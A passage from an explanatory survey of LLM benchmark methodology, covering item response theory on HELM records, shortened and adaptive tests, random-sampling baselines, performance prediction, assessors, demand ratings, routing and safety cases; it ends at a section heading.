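The test chooses the first item using a starting guess of the model's ability, such as the average. A correct answer raises the estimate, so the next item is usually harder. The test ends when it reaches a fixed number of items or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

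Adding up the information from several items assumes that their results are correlated only because they all depend on the model's ability. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that real benchmark data violate this assumption. For example, a model that misreads a story may fail all five questions about it. Adding up the information would treat these failures as independent evidence and make the standard error too small.

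### Fitting IRT to HELM's records

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to 22 HELM scenarios in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, a separate paper from their study of faulty questions. The data they released, the ReEval matrix, is mostly empty. The paper reports 172 models and 217,268 questions, while the matrix has 183 models and 84,327 questions, so the paper's results don't come from exactly the released data.

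An item's difficulty can't be usefully estimated if no model solves it, because the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. One item in Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the matrix, which asks models to complete the sentence "The author of Mikraot Gedolot is", has a solve rate of 0%. Truong and colleagues removed items on which every model got the same score.

The fit was tested by hiding 20% of the recorded answers and predicting them. Accuracy was measured with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The Rasch model scored 0.83 with one ability estimate per AI model, and 0.87 with a separate estimate for each dataset. The two- and three-parameter versions did no better, probably because there were too few AI models to estimate the extra parameters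 well.

An AUC of 0.83 is weaker evidence for the ability estimates than it seems, because much of the predictive power came from difficulty alone. Some questions are hard for almost every model. A second experiment is more convincing. For each dataset, the team left one model out of the fitting and then scored it on 100 sets of 100 questions, half of them deliberately easy and half hard. The model's average score was often far from its result on the full dataset, while the Rasch estimates stayed close. This supports using IRT to compare models in a matrix with so many missing results.

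Measuring a new question's difficulty normally requires answers from many models. Truong and colleagues instead predict it from the question's text. Meta's Llama 3 8B converts each question, along with a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula computes the difficulty from them. The predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from answers did. However, the held-out questions came from datasets that were also used to fit the formula, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a new kind of test.

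Adaptive tests needed 53% fewer questions on average than tests with randomly selected questions to reach 95% reliability, and up to 86% fewer on some datasets. Reliability here is the share of the variation in estimated abilities that isn't due to measurement error. The 200 test-takers were simulated, with answers that followed the Rasch model exactly, so the savings for real models could be smaller. In a test of one real model on one dataset, Truong and colleagues report that adaptive selection estimated the ability of Llama 3.1 8B more accurately than random selection across 200 questions about toxic comments.

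Adaptive tests also need many questions at every level of difficulty. To fill gaps, the team trained a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. On test data, the new questions missed the requested difficulty by 0.15 on average, but their difficulty was predicted by the formula rather than measured from models' answers. The team also tested models on newly written questions for AIR-Bench, the safety test. For the eight models left out of the fitting, abilities estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the original ones. The new questions therefore measure something similar, though eight models are too few for a precise figure.

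HELM now includes adaptive testing, with difficulties for the 22 datasets already calculated.

### Combining HELM with the Open LLM Leaderboard

The ReEval matrix has few models for its number of questions, while the Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines the two sources for the 14,042 questions in MMLU. The data cover 6,544 models, of which 6,465 appear only on the leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 in both. The paper fits a separate two-parameter model to each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a language model can have different abilities in law and physics.

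The leaderboard's files contain the probability that a model gave to each answer option, while the HELM records give only right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu use both. If q is the recorded score and P is the probability from the IRT formula, each answer contributes

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

to the total that the software maximizes. For a HELM answer, q is 0 or 1, and this is the standard calculation. For a leaderboard answer, q can be anything from 0 to 1. A probability carries more detail because it distinguishes a lucky guess from a confident answer.

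The method assumes that, for a given ability and item, both kinds of score have the same expected value. This is doubtful because the leaderboard scores the probability a model gives the correct option, while HELM scores only the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% and each of the other three 20%. The leaderboard's score is 0.4, but HELM's is always 1. If one wrong option had 45% instead, the leaderboard's score could still be 0.4, but HELM's would be 0. The assumption would be more reasonable if HELM sampled answers according to their probabilities, since the model would then be right about 40% of the time.

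For the 22 models on both HELM and the leaderboard, HELM answers tended to give higher ability estimates than leaderboard answers. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the leaderboard's probabilities to right-or-wrong scores by taking the most likely option as the model's answer, accuracy moved much closer to HELM's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects. Different prompts or model versions may explain some of them.

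Combining the sources also did not make the abilities of these models more precise than the leaderboard data alone:

| Answers used | Typical standard error of ability |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard only | 0.126 |
| HELM only | 0.502 |
| Both | 0.175 |

The errors are in standard deviations of ability among the leaderboard's models and are calculated as if the item values were known. Adding HELM's answers to the leaderboard's raised the error because the method gives right-or-wrong scores the same weight as probabilities, although right-or-wrong scores are much noisier. With HELM alone, the error ranged from 0.08 in professional law, which has 1,534 questions, to 1.90 in medical genetics, which has 100.

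Item estimates also improved only a little, mainly because HELM added so few models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in an item's values is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models. Going from 6,487 models to 6,544 would therefore reduce the error by only about 0.4%, even if the new answers were as precise as the old ones. In the same simulations, adding a few right-or-wrong records to a set of probabilities can make item estimates worse.

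The combined analysis covers more models by putting those with only right-or-wrong records, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on the same scale as thousands of open models. Because the protocols differ, small gaps between a HELM model and a leaderboard model mean little.

The analysis also provides item estimates for a very large set of MMLU questions. About a quarter of the questions (3,697) have a discrimination of zero, so an adaptive test would never choose them. The method doesn't allow negative values, so questions on which stronger models do worse also end up at zero. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions have zero discrimination. A single factor explains 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 21% in high school mathematics, so a single ability describes performance much better in psychology than in mathematics.

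### Shorter tests, from HELM to fluid benchmarking

In 2023, Perlitz and colleagues proposed Flash-HELM, which reduces computation by concentrating on the highest-ranked models. This suits leaderboards, where readers care most about the order at the top. Truong and colleagues object that lower-ranked models matter too, especially for safety, and that the random samples Flash-HELM uses can give large errors.

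In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues introduced tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory (IRT) to estimate a model's score on a full test. The evaluator runs the model on selected items, estimates its ability, and uses the IRT formula to predict its results on the rest. If a model solves 60 of 100 selected items and is predicted to solve 70% of the other 900, its estimated score is (60 + 630) ÷ 1,000 = 69%.

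Kipnis and colleagues built metabench in the same year from the records of more than 5,000 models. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 items. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied IRT to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and built smaller tests whose results agreed better with human preferences.

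tinyBenchmarks and metabench give every model the same items, while fluid benchmarking, the method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. The study fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results of 102 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, separately for each of six benchmarks. It then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points during their training. Short tests are useful here because developers need to check a model many times as it improves.

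The study compares methods on two main measures, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is the gap between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on a different test of the same ability. Variation is how much the score fluctuates between successive points in training.

| Method | Items per benchmark | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
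| Random items, IRT ability | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Fluid benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| Fluid benchmarking | 143 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Random items, accuracy | 500 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Fluid benchmarking | 10 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

The first four rows show that replacing accuracy with IRT ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, while choosing items adaptively accounts for most of the reduction in variation. Fluid benchmarking is only slightly better than metabench on rank distance, but its variation is less than a third of metabench's.

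According to the study, fluid benchmarking beats random sampling on MMLU with fifty times fewer items. The advantage is smaller in the last two rows, which average all six benchmarks. There, fluid benchmarking with 10 items is only slightly worse on both measures than random sampling with 500.

Adaptive selection also mostly avoids items with wrong answer keys, because it tends to choose items with high discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for fluid benchmarking. Testing can also stop once the estimate reaches a set level of precision. In one training run, this took about 20 items at the start and more than 80 midway.

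Models tested adaptively answer different items, so their records are less useful for item-by-item comparisons. The method also relies on older models' results to estimate item difficulty. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* acknowledges, the items that none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach these items, and the test can't tell the harder ones from the easier ones, so someone has to keep adding new models and refitting the item values.

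Refitting everything when new tests are added can shift the whole scale. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping old item values fixed. They first fit a group of datasets together on a set of reference models. When they add a dataset, they estimate only its own item values. For instance, if reference models with an ability of 1 solve a new item half the time, its difficulty is 1 on the existing scale. However, any errors in the old values also affect the new ones.

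### Comparison with random sampling

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked whether such methods beat a random sample. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Every method could use the old models' answers to all the items but the new models' answers to only 50. They scored each method by the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true scores on the full benchmark.

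In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose the old and new models at random from the same group, with three-quarters as old models. In the second, the old models were the weakest half and the new ones were the strongest 30%. These are the results for six of the methods:

| Method | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
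| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, the best approach was to choose items at random and use regression to predict the full score from the answers. Searching 10,000 sets of items for a good one made little difference. With or without this search, regression beat GP-IRT, which selects items more carefully, and Anchor Points, which groups similar items to pick representative ones. The choice of items seems to matter less than how the evaluator uses the answers.

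Regression failed badly when the new models were stronger than the old ones. A simple example suggests why. Suppose the old models average 40%, and regression learns to halve a new model's distance from that average, because part of any unusual result on 50 items is luck. A similar model that gets 44% on the sample receives an estimate of 42%, which is sensible. But a much stronger model that gets 80% receives an estimate of only 60%. Using more items didn't solve the problem. With 200 items, the gap for the simpler regression method was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for a plain average.

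GP-IRT did much better, with a gap only slightly larger than the plain average's, so the case against shortened tests is much stronger for regression than for IRT. However, IRT gave no benefit here either, and evaluators most often want to test new models that may be better than the old ones.

The only method that beat the plain average in both experiments was AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the old models' results, then corrects the average using the sampled items:

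estimate = average prediction on all items + (actual average on sample − average prediction on sample)

If the predictions average 70% on the whole test and 65% on the sample, but the model scores 60% on the sample, the estimate is 70 + (60 − 65) = 65%. This correction limits the error that poor predictions can cause. For stronger models, AIPW reduced the gap by an average of 12.6% with 50 items, but only 2.3% with 200.

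Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random sample with twice as many items, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models, where a plain average of 100 random items had a gap of 3.1 points and the best result with 50 items was 4.0. They don't support it for similar models, where regression with 50 items had a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100 random items.

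The second experiment is a hard test because it leaves out the models in the middle, so every new model is clearly better than every old one. A new release that only slightly beats its predecessors should be easier to predict. The study also doesn't include adaptive tests, so it isn't direct evidence against fluid benchmarking.

Each of the 11 methods either assumes that the old models answered every item or needs no old models, which is a problem for a matrix as incomplete as ReEval. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes a way to predict scores from the available stored responses, even if the models answered different items.

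### Unlucky samples

A random sample is a good default, but a single one can be misleading. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, estimates from 5% of the items were off by an average of 4.6 points with random samples and 4.9 with tinyBenchmarks. But Zhang and colleagues found a clear advantage for GP-IRT among similar models, so the value of IRT may depend on the benchmarks and on how many old models are available.

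Most random samples gave small errors, but a few gave very large ones. Models tend to find the same items hard, so an unusually easy sample raises nearly all their scores at once. Ling and colleagues give a formula for the standard deviation of this shared error:

s = √[(N − k) ÷ (k(N − 1))] × σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ M]

N is the number of items in the full test, k the number in the sample and M the number of models. σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' scores. With 50 items from a test of 1,000, 100 models, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, s is about 3.8 percentage points. If the models' results were unrelated (ρ = 0), s would be only 0.7 points. When results are correlated, testing more models barely reduces s, because all the models answer the same sample, which may be easier or harder than the full test.

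If all the models answer the same sample of items, an error they share distorts their ranking less than their scores. The error matters more when an evaluator compares a score from a short test with one from the full test or from a different sample.

Ling and colleagues' solution, BestRand, draws many random samples from a pool of items that a few "probe" models have already answered. It keeps the sample on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. On the text benchmarks, this reduced the average error across all sample sizes from 3.5 points to 2.9. An evaluator who has item-level records can use the recorded models as probes without extra runs, as long as those models answered the whole pool under the same settings.

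## Predicting success on new tasks and items

Shortened tests estimate a model's score on questions that other models have already answered. Developers and users also want to predict how a model will do on work with no recorded results. They may want to predict its average on a task, such as 70% on a set of law questions, or whether it will get a particular question right. Even a perfect forecast of the average can't predict which questions the model will get right, because it gives every question the same 70% chance. Researchers have used BIG-bench's task averages to predict performance on whole tasks, but predicting individual answers requires item-level records.

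### Predicting task averages from BIG-bench

Ye and colleagues used their BIG-bench records to train and test predictors. A predictor estimates the score in a record from the model's family and size, the task and the number of solved examples. The simplest of the seven methods they compared is

predicted score = overall average + model effect + task effect

If the overall average is 0.40, a model usually scores 0.10 above it and a task usually comes out 0.15 below it, the prediction is 0.35. The other methods can also learn that certain models suit certain tasks. Two of them, a small neural network and a method that combines many decision trees, did best, with a typical error below 0.05 and an R² above 0.95. R² measures how much better the predictions are than always guessing the average:

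R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² ÷ Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average score has an R² of 0. Part of the high R² comes from differences between tasks. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a yes-or-no task and almost 0 on a task that requires an exact answer, so a predictor can raise its R² a lot just by learning each task's usual score.

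The way Ye and colleagues divided the records also makes the method look better than it is. They randomly assigned about 80% of the records to training and the rest to testing. Suppose the predictor has to estimate a model's score on a task with two solved examples. If the model's scores on that task with one and three examples are also on record, there is only about a 4% chance that both are missing from the training data, so the predictor can nearly always use at least one of them. It can also use scores from a nearly identical model, since the records include BIG-G at two temperatures.

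Ye and colleagues therefore tried harder ways of dividing the records. In the hardest, they chose some model families and some tasks, then removed every record of a chosen family on a chosen task. R² fell to 0.86, so the unexplained share of the variation rose from about 5% to 14%. If the scores are equally spread out in both tests, the typical error is about two-thirds larger.

Even in this test, the training data included the held-out model families' results on other tasks and other families' results on the held-out tasks. The predictor's only information about a task is its name, so it can't estimate scores on a task that no model has been tested on. The 0.86 applies to a developer who has tested a new model on part of BIG-bench and wants to estimate its scores on the rest.

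### Choosing which tasks to run

That developer also has to decide which BIG-bench tasks to run. Ye and colleagues looked for small sets of tasks that would best let their predictor estimate a new model family's scores on the other tasks. They tried 5,000 random sets of each size and kept the best. The best set of eight tasks was as informative as the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and so were sets of 16 tasks picked at random.

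Predictions from a poorly chosen set of tasks can reverse the comparison between two models. On the full suite, GPT-3 Large beats a 2-billion-parameter BIG-G model on 30.4% of tasks, loses on 14.3% and ties on the rest. In the scores predicted from BIG-Bench Hard, it wins on 9.8% and loses on 20.1%. In those predicted from a better set of 24 tasks, it wins on 24.6% and loses on 19.1%, which correctly puts it ahead.

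BIG-Bench Hard's designers picked its tasks for difficulty, not for predicting performance on other tasks. Variety seems to matter more for prediction. When Ye and colleagues grouped similar tasks and took one from each group, the resulting sets predicted at least as well as those from the search. The data cover so few model families that it is hard to know how well any of these sets would work for a very different model.

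### Larger models and failed forecasts

Developers would most like to predict the scores of models larger than any they have tested. Ye and colleagues held out the largest PaLM model in one test and the largest GPT-3 model in another, and their predictor did poorly in both. It did much better when given a tenth of the held-out model's records. In their other tests, its errors were often overestimates, including predictions of sudden jumps in ability that never happened.

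Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* forecasts scores from the amount of computation used in training, with data from 36 model sizes. Its forecasts across a tenfold increase in computation were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall BIG-Bench Hard score and 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks. An overall score is easier to forecast because a task that improves more than expected can offset one that improves less. An 18-point error could be large enough to misjudge whether a model will be useful for a particular task.

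A forum post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, reports a more complete failure of prediction. How much PaLM improved on a task between 8 and 62 billion parameters was almost unrelated to how much it improved between 62 and 540 billion, with an R² of 0.04. This doesn't contradict the 0.95 from BIG-bench, which concerns scores rather than improvements. A hard task can stay hard for every model, which makes its scores predictable even when the improvements from one size to the next look random.

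The post's method also makes improvement look less predictable than it is, because the 62-billion-parameter model's score is both the end of the first gain and the start of the second. If that score is 5 points too high by chance on some task, the first gain comes out 5 points too large and the second 5 points too small. Such errors can hide a real relationship between the two gains.

### Predicting from a description of the task

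A predictor that reads a task's description could in principle handle a task with no records. Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024), in *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, gave predictors only a task's instructions and had them predict a model's average score. For GPT-4's exact-match scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, always guessing the average gave a typical error of 36.4 points. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained to make these predictions, had an error of 37.2 and had learned to give roughly the same answer for every task.

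A predictor about 36 times larger, LLaMA-13B, reduced the error to 22.4 points. This is a real improvement, but the predictions are still too inaccurate for most decisions, and on a second measure, based on overlapping words, the gain was only about 2 points. Nadkarni and colleagues also note that this predictor takes about as much compute to run as many of the models whose scores it predicts. They had only about 120 tasks, roughly 96 of them for training, so the poor predictions may partly reflect a lack of data, but adding BIG-bench instructions to the training data made little difference.

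In *Predictive Indicators of the Performance of Large Language Models*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Link, Berman and colleagues had similar trouble predicting performance from features of the model and the task. Two of their statistical models had difficulty converging on a solution. The researchers suggest that pass-or-fail results may contain too little information for such predictions.

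Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, assembled a larger collection of 2,290 pairs, each matching a description with a score, from 1,519 papers. Their test set includes papers published after the predicting model's knowledge cutoff, because the model could otherwise appear to forecast a result that was in its training data.

### How an assessor learns from item-level records

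An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a given item. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, describe the usual procedure for building one:

1. Take the item-level records of one language model, with the text of each item and a score of 0 or 1.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers, for example an embedding, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
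3. Train a classifier on most of the items to estimate the probability of success from these numbers.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining items.

The assessor uses neither the correct answer nor the model's reply, so a company can run it on a customer's question before running the model, and send the question elsewhere if the estimated chance of success is low. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small assessor could reject almost half of a much larger model's failures in advance. To judge such a figure, readers also need to know what share of successes the assessor rejected, because rejecting half of all questions at random would also reject about half of the failures.

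The main alternative is the model's own confidence, which Schellaert and colleagues compared with assessors on BIG-bench. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) cite Schellaert's doctoral thesis for the claim that models' own estimates are no better than those of external assessors. A model's own estimate is also less practical, because someone has to run the model to get it and many methods need access to the model's internal probabilities.

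### Four ways to score an assessor

In this invented example, an assessor predicts one model's results on five items:

| Item | Predicted chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and result:

Brier score = Σ(predicted chance − result)² ÷ number of items

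Lower is better. This assessor gets 0.14, while one that predicted the model's average of 0.6 for every item would get 0.24.

AUC, which the Rasch study in the previous section also used, measures only how well an assessor ranks the items. The assessor gives the solved item the higher chance in five of the six possible pairs of a solved and a failed item, so its AUC is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an assessor can have a perfect AUC even when its probabilities are nearly useless as estimates of the chance of success. For example, an assessor that gives every solved item 0.51 and every failed item 0.49 has an AUC of 1, but its Brier score is 0.24, the same as that of the constant guess.

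To measure calibration error, the evaluator groups items with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. If the model solves 65% of the items that the assessor gave about an 80% chance of success, that group is off by about 15 percentage points. An assessor can have low calibration error without separating successes from failures at all. For example, if it predicts the model's average success rate for every item, it will have almost no calibration error on items similar to those used to compute the average.

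*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, uses a measure closer to practice. The user sets a maximum error rate, such as 5%, and the assessor rejects the items on which it rates the model's success least likely, until the error rate on the rest is within that limit. The pair's score is the share of items that remain. In the example, a user who accepts no errors can keep items 1 and 2, or 40% of the test, while a user who accepts a 25% error rate can keep four items.

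This measure can favour a model with a lower average score. *PredictaBoard* compares two self-driving systems, one that fails predictably at night and one that is better overall but fails at random. Suppose the first handles 80% of journeys and the second 90%. If all the first system's failures happen at night, its owner can use it by day without errors. The second system's owner can't get the error rate below 10% by rejecting journeys, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones will fail.

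### Predicting for a new model from 100 answers

Training an assessor for one model takes thousands of that model's answers, and developers release new versions frequently. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to reduce the number of answers needed from each new model by training a generic assessor on the records of many models. It describes each model by its results on about 100 reference items. For a new model, the evaluator collects its results on those items and gives them to the assessor, along with the text of the item whose result is being predicted.

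They tested this on two collections. From HELM Lite, a smaller successor to HELM, they took 30 models and 4,285 items. They had to leave out tasks without right-or-wrong scores and tasks where some models had received more solved examples than others. The second collection, KindsOfReasoning, combines 22 existing datasets with 37,529 items, and they ran 14 OpenAI models on it. They deliberately chose new models that differed from the old ones. For HELM Lite, the new models came from Anthropic and Meta, which had no models in the training data. For KindsOfReasoning, they were all versions of GPT-4.

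When the test items came from the same mix of datasets as the training items, the generic assessor was only slightly worse than assessors built for each model. It used a model's answers to just 100 reference items, while an assessor built for a single model used that model's answers to 3,000 HELM Lite items. Reference items chosen at random worked about as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods. Random samples also worked well in studies of shortened tests.

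Predictions were worse on unfamiliar kinds of items, such as arithmetic for an assessor trained without it. In some of these tests, even the assessors built for a single model did poorly, despite having thousands of its answers. In four of the seven tests, the generic assessor did worse than a simpler method that ignored either the older models' records or the new model's 100 answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the generic assessor had probably learned patterns specific to the training datasets. They also suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar kinds of items, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from a weakness of the embeddings, which mainly represent what a question is about, even though two questions on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty.

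### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues replaced embeddings with ratings of what each item requires. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual the item is and how long it takes. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

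For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make the scales comparable, the team aimed for roughly one person in 10^(level − 1) to be able to solve an item at a given level, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. This is a rule of thumb that they didn't test on a sample of people.

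Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on these scales. The instructions for each scale described every level and gave three examples. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index for which 0.7 usually counts as good. Using raters from outside the team would have better tested whether other people understand the scales in the same way.

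### From ratings to ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to measure 18 abilities of a model. For knowledge of natural science, for instance, they take the items at each level of that scale, discard any rated higher on another scale, and calculate the model's success rate on the rest. They then fit a falling curve through these rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B this was 4.3, based on 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

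This measure of ability doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the abilities in item response theory. It is also less sensitive than average accuracy to the mix of easy and hard items. Llama's accuracy on those items was 62%. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item would lower the accuracy to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability.

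A model's estimated ability is not fully independent of the test's items. An item rated 4 for science may need any level of reasoning from none up to 4. A test with more items that need a lot of reasoning would lower the success rate at that level, and so the estimated ability. The curve also depends on the assumption that success falls to zero by level 20, and that point has half of the total weight in the fit. Abilities above 5, which several models have, are therefore extrapolations beyond the tested items.

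The profiles help explain confusing results. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item rates 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while a typical hard OlymMATH item rates around 4 and sometimes 5.

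### Predictions on unfamiliar tasks

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor that uses only an item's 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that use the item's text, one based on word embeddings and the other a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict success. These averages come from the paper's preprint (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) and give more weight to the more accurate language models. Each cell shows the AUC, with the calibration error in brackets.

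| Test items | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the trained Llama rank items equally well. On new tasks, the ratings rank items slightly better, and their advantage in calibration is much clearer. A new task can still come from a benchmark whose other tasks were in the training data. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks, the ratings' AUC fell to 0.75 and their calibration error rose to 0.04, while the two text-based assessors declined considerably more.

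The drop for new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, at between 0.05 and 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves too few failures to learn from. The problem will be worse for today's models, since the strongest of the 15 is a December 2024 version of o1.

The comparison with text-only methods also favours the ratings. The word embeddings come from GloVe, a method from 2014, and Pacchiardi and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's newer embeddings usually predict success better. The comparison with the trained Llama is fairer, but that model has to estimate an item's difficulty itself, whereas the ratings come from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. When the researchers used an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B as the rater, predictions became moderately worse, so the advantage comes partly from the rater and partly from the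 scales.

The team also removed items that GPT-4o flagged as mislabelled, subjective or ambiguous, and another 12% on which two AI graders didn't clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer. This filtering makes sense for studying the scales, because no assessor can predict a wrong answer key. But real users don't filter their questions this way, so predictions may be less accurate in everyday use.

### Using stored results to route questions

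A company with access to several models can use assessors to choose between them. A router estimates each model's chance of success on a question and sends the question to the model most likely to succeed. In 2023, Shnitzer and colleagues built a router using HELM's records. RouteLLM, a 2025 system, instead learns from people's preferences between answers.

Routing helps only if the models fail on different items, and average scores can't show whether they do. In the invented matrix of models A to D, A and B each solve four of the six items but never fail the same one, so a perfect router between them would solve all six.

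Routers can also take cost into account, for example by choosing the model with the highest

expected benefit = chance of success × value of a correct answer − cost

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents, a large model costs 3 cents per question and a small one costs 0.2 cents. If their chances of answering correctly are 95% and 80%, the small model is the better choice, with an expected value after cost of 7.8 cents compared with 6.5. On a harder question, with chances of 90% and 40%, the large model is better, at 6 cents compared with 3.8.

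A router's estimates for the models it picks tend to be too high, because it favours whichever model its assessors overrate. Suppose two models each have a true 80% chance of success, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate will be 90% three times out of four and 70% otherwise, so the chosen model's estimate averages 85%. Evaluators therefore have to judge a router by the answers it delivers rather than by its predictions.

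Zhou and colleagues propose routing by demand ratings. They think such routers could conceivably work well on new kinds of questions, but they didn't test one. If every scale needs its own request to GPT-4o, rating one question takes 18 requests, which could easily cost more than asking the best model directly. A cheaper rater or fewer scales would lower the cost, and the preprint reports that six of the dimensions predict success almost as well as all of them.

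### What an assessor can add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can use an assessor in a safety case to set a rule for when to use the system. For instance, the developer might show that a medical model makes few errors on the questions that pass the assessor, and that a doctor handles the others. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues call the region where a model is reliable its "safe zone".

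Such a rule has to be tested on fresh items, because a threshold performs better on the items used to choose it than on new ones. If the model makes no errors on n accepted items, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 accepted items without an error, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The largest test in the HELM Lite experiments had 1,557 items, so even a perfect result there could only show an error rate below about 0.2%. This might be enough for a homework helper, but not for a system that makes thousands of medical decisions a day.

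The limit applies only to questions like those in the test. The results for new tasks and benchmarks give good reason to expect worse predictions on other kinds of questions, but they don't show how much worse in any particular case. Attackers are a greater problem, because they can search for questions that the assessor accepts and the model gets wrong. Developers can run the same search first, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using assessors to direct it towards a model's weak points. The rule also needs rechecking whenever the developer updates the model, because the records describe the old version.

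Most of these assessors predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful, so an accurate answer to a question about making a weapon would count as a success. They also treat all errors alike, so a wrong date and a fatal dose have the same effect on the error rate. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of Zhou's co-authors hopes to extend the scales to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. An assessor for propensities would need records of how models behave when they have an opportunity to deceive or cause harm, which a test of right and wrong answers doesn't provide.

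## Comparing models item by item

People most often use benchmark results to decide which of two models is better. If both models have answered the same items, comparing them item by item is usually more precise than comparing their average scores. Item-level records can also show where the better model does worse, whether a different scoring rule would change the result, and how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

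### Subtracting scores on the same item

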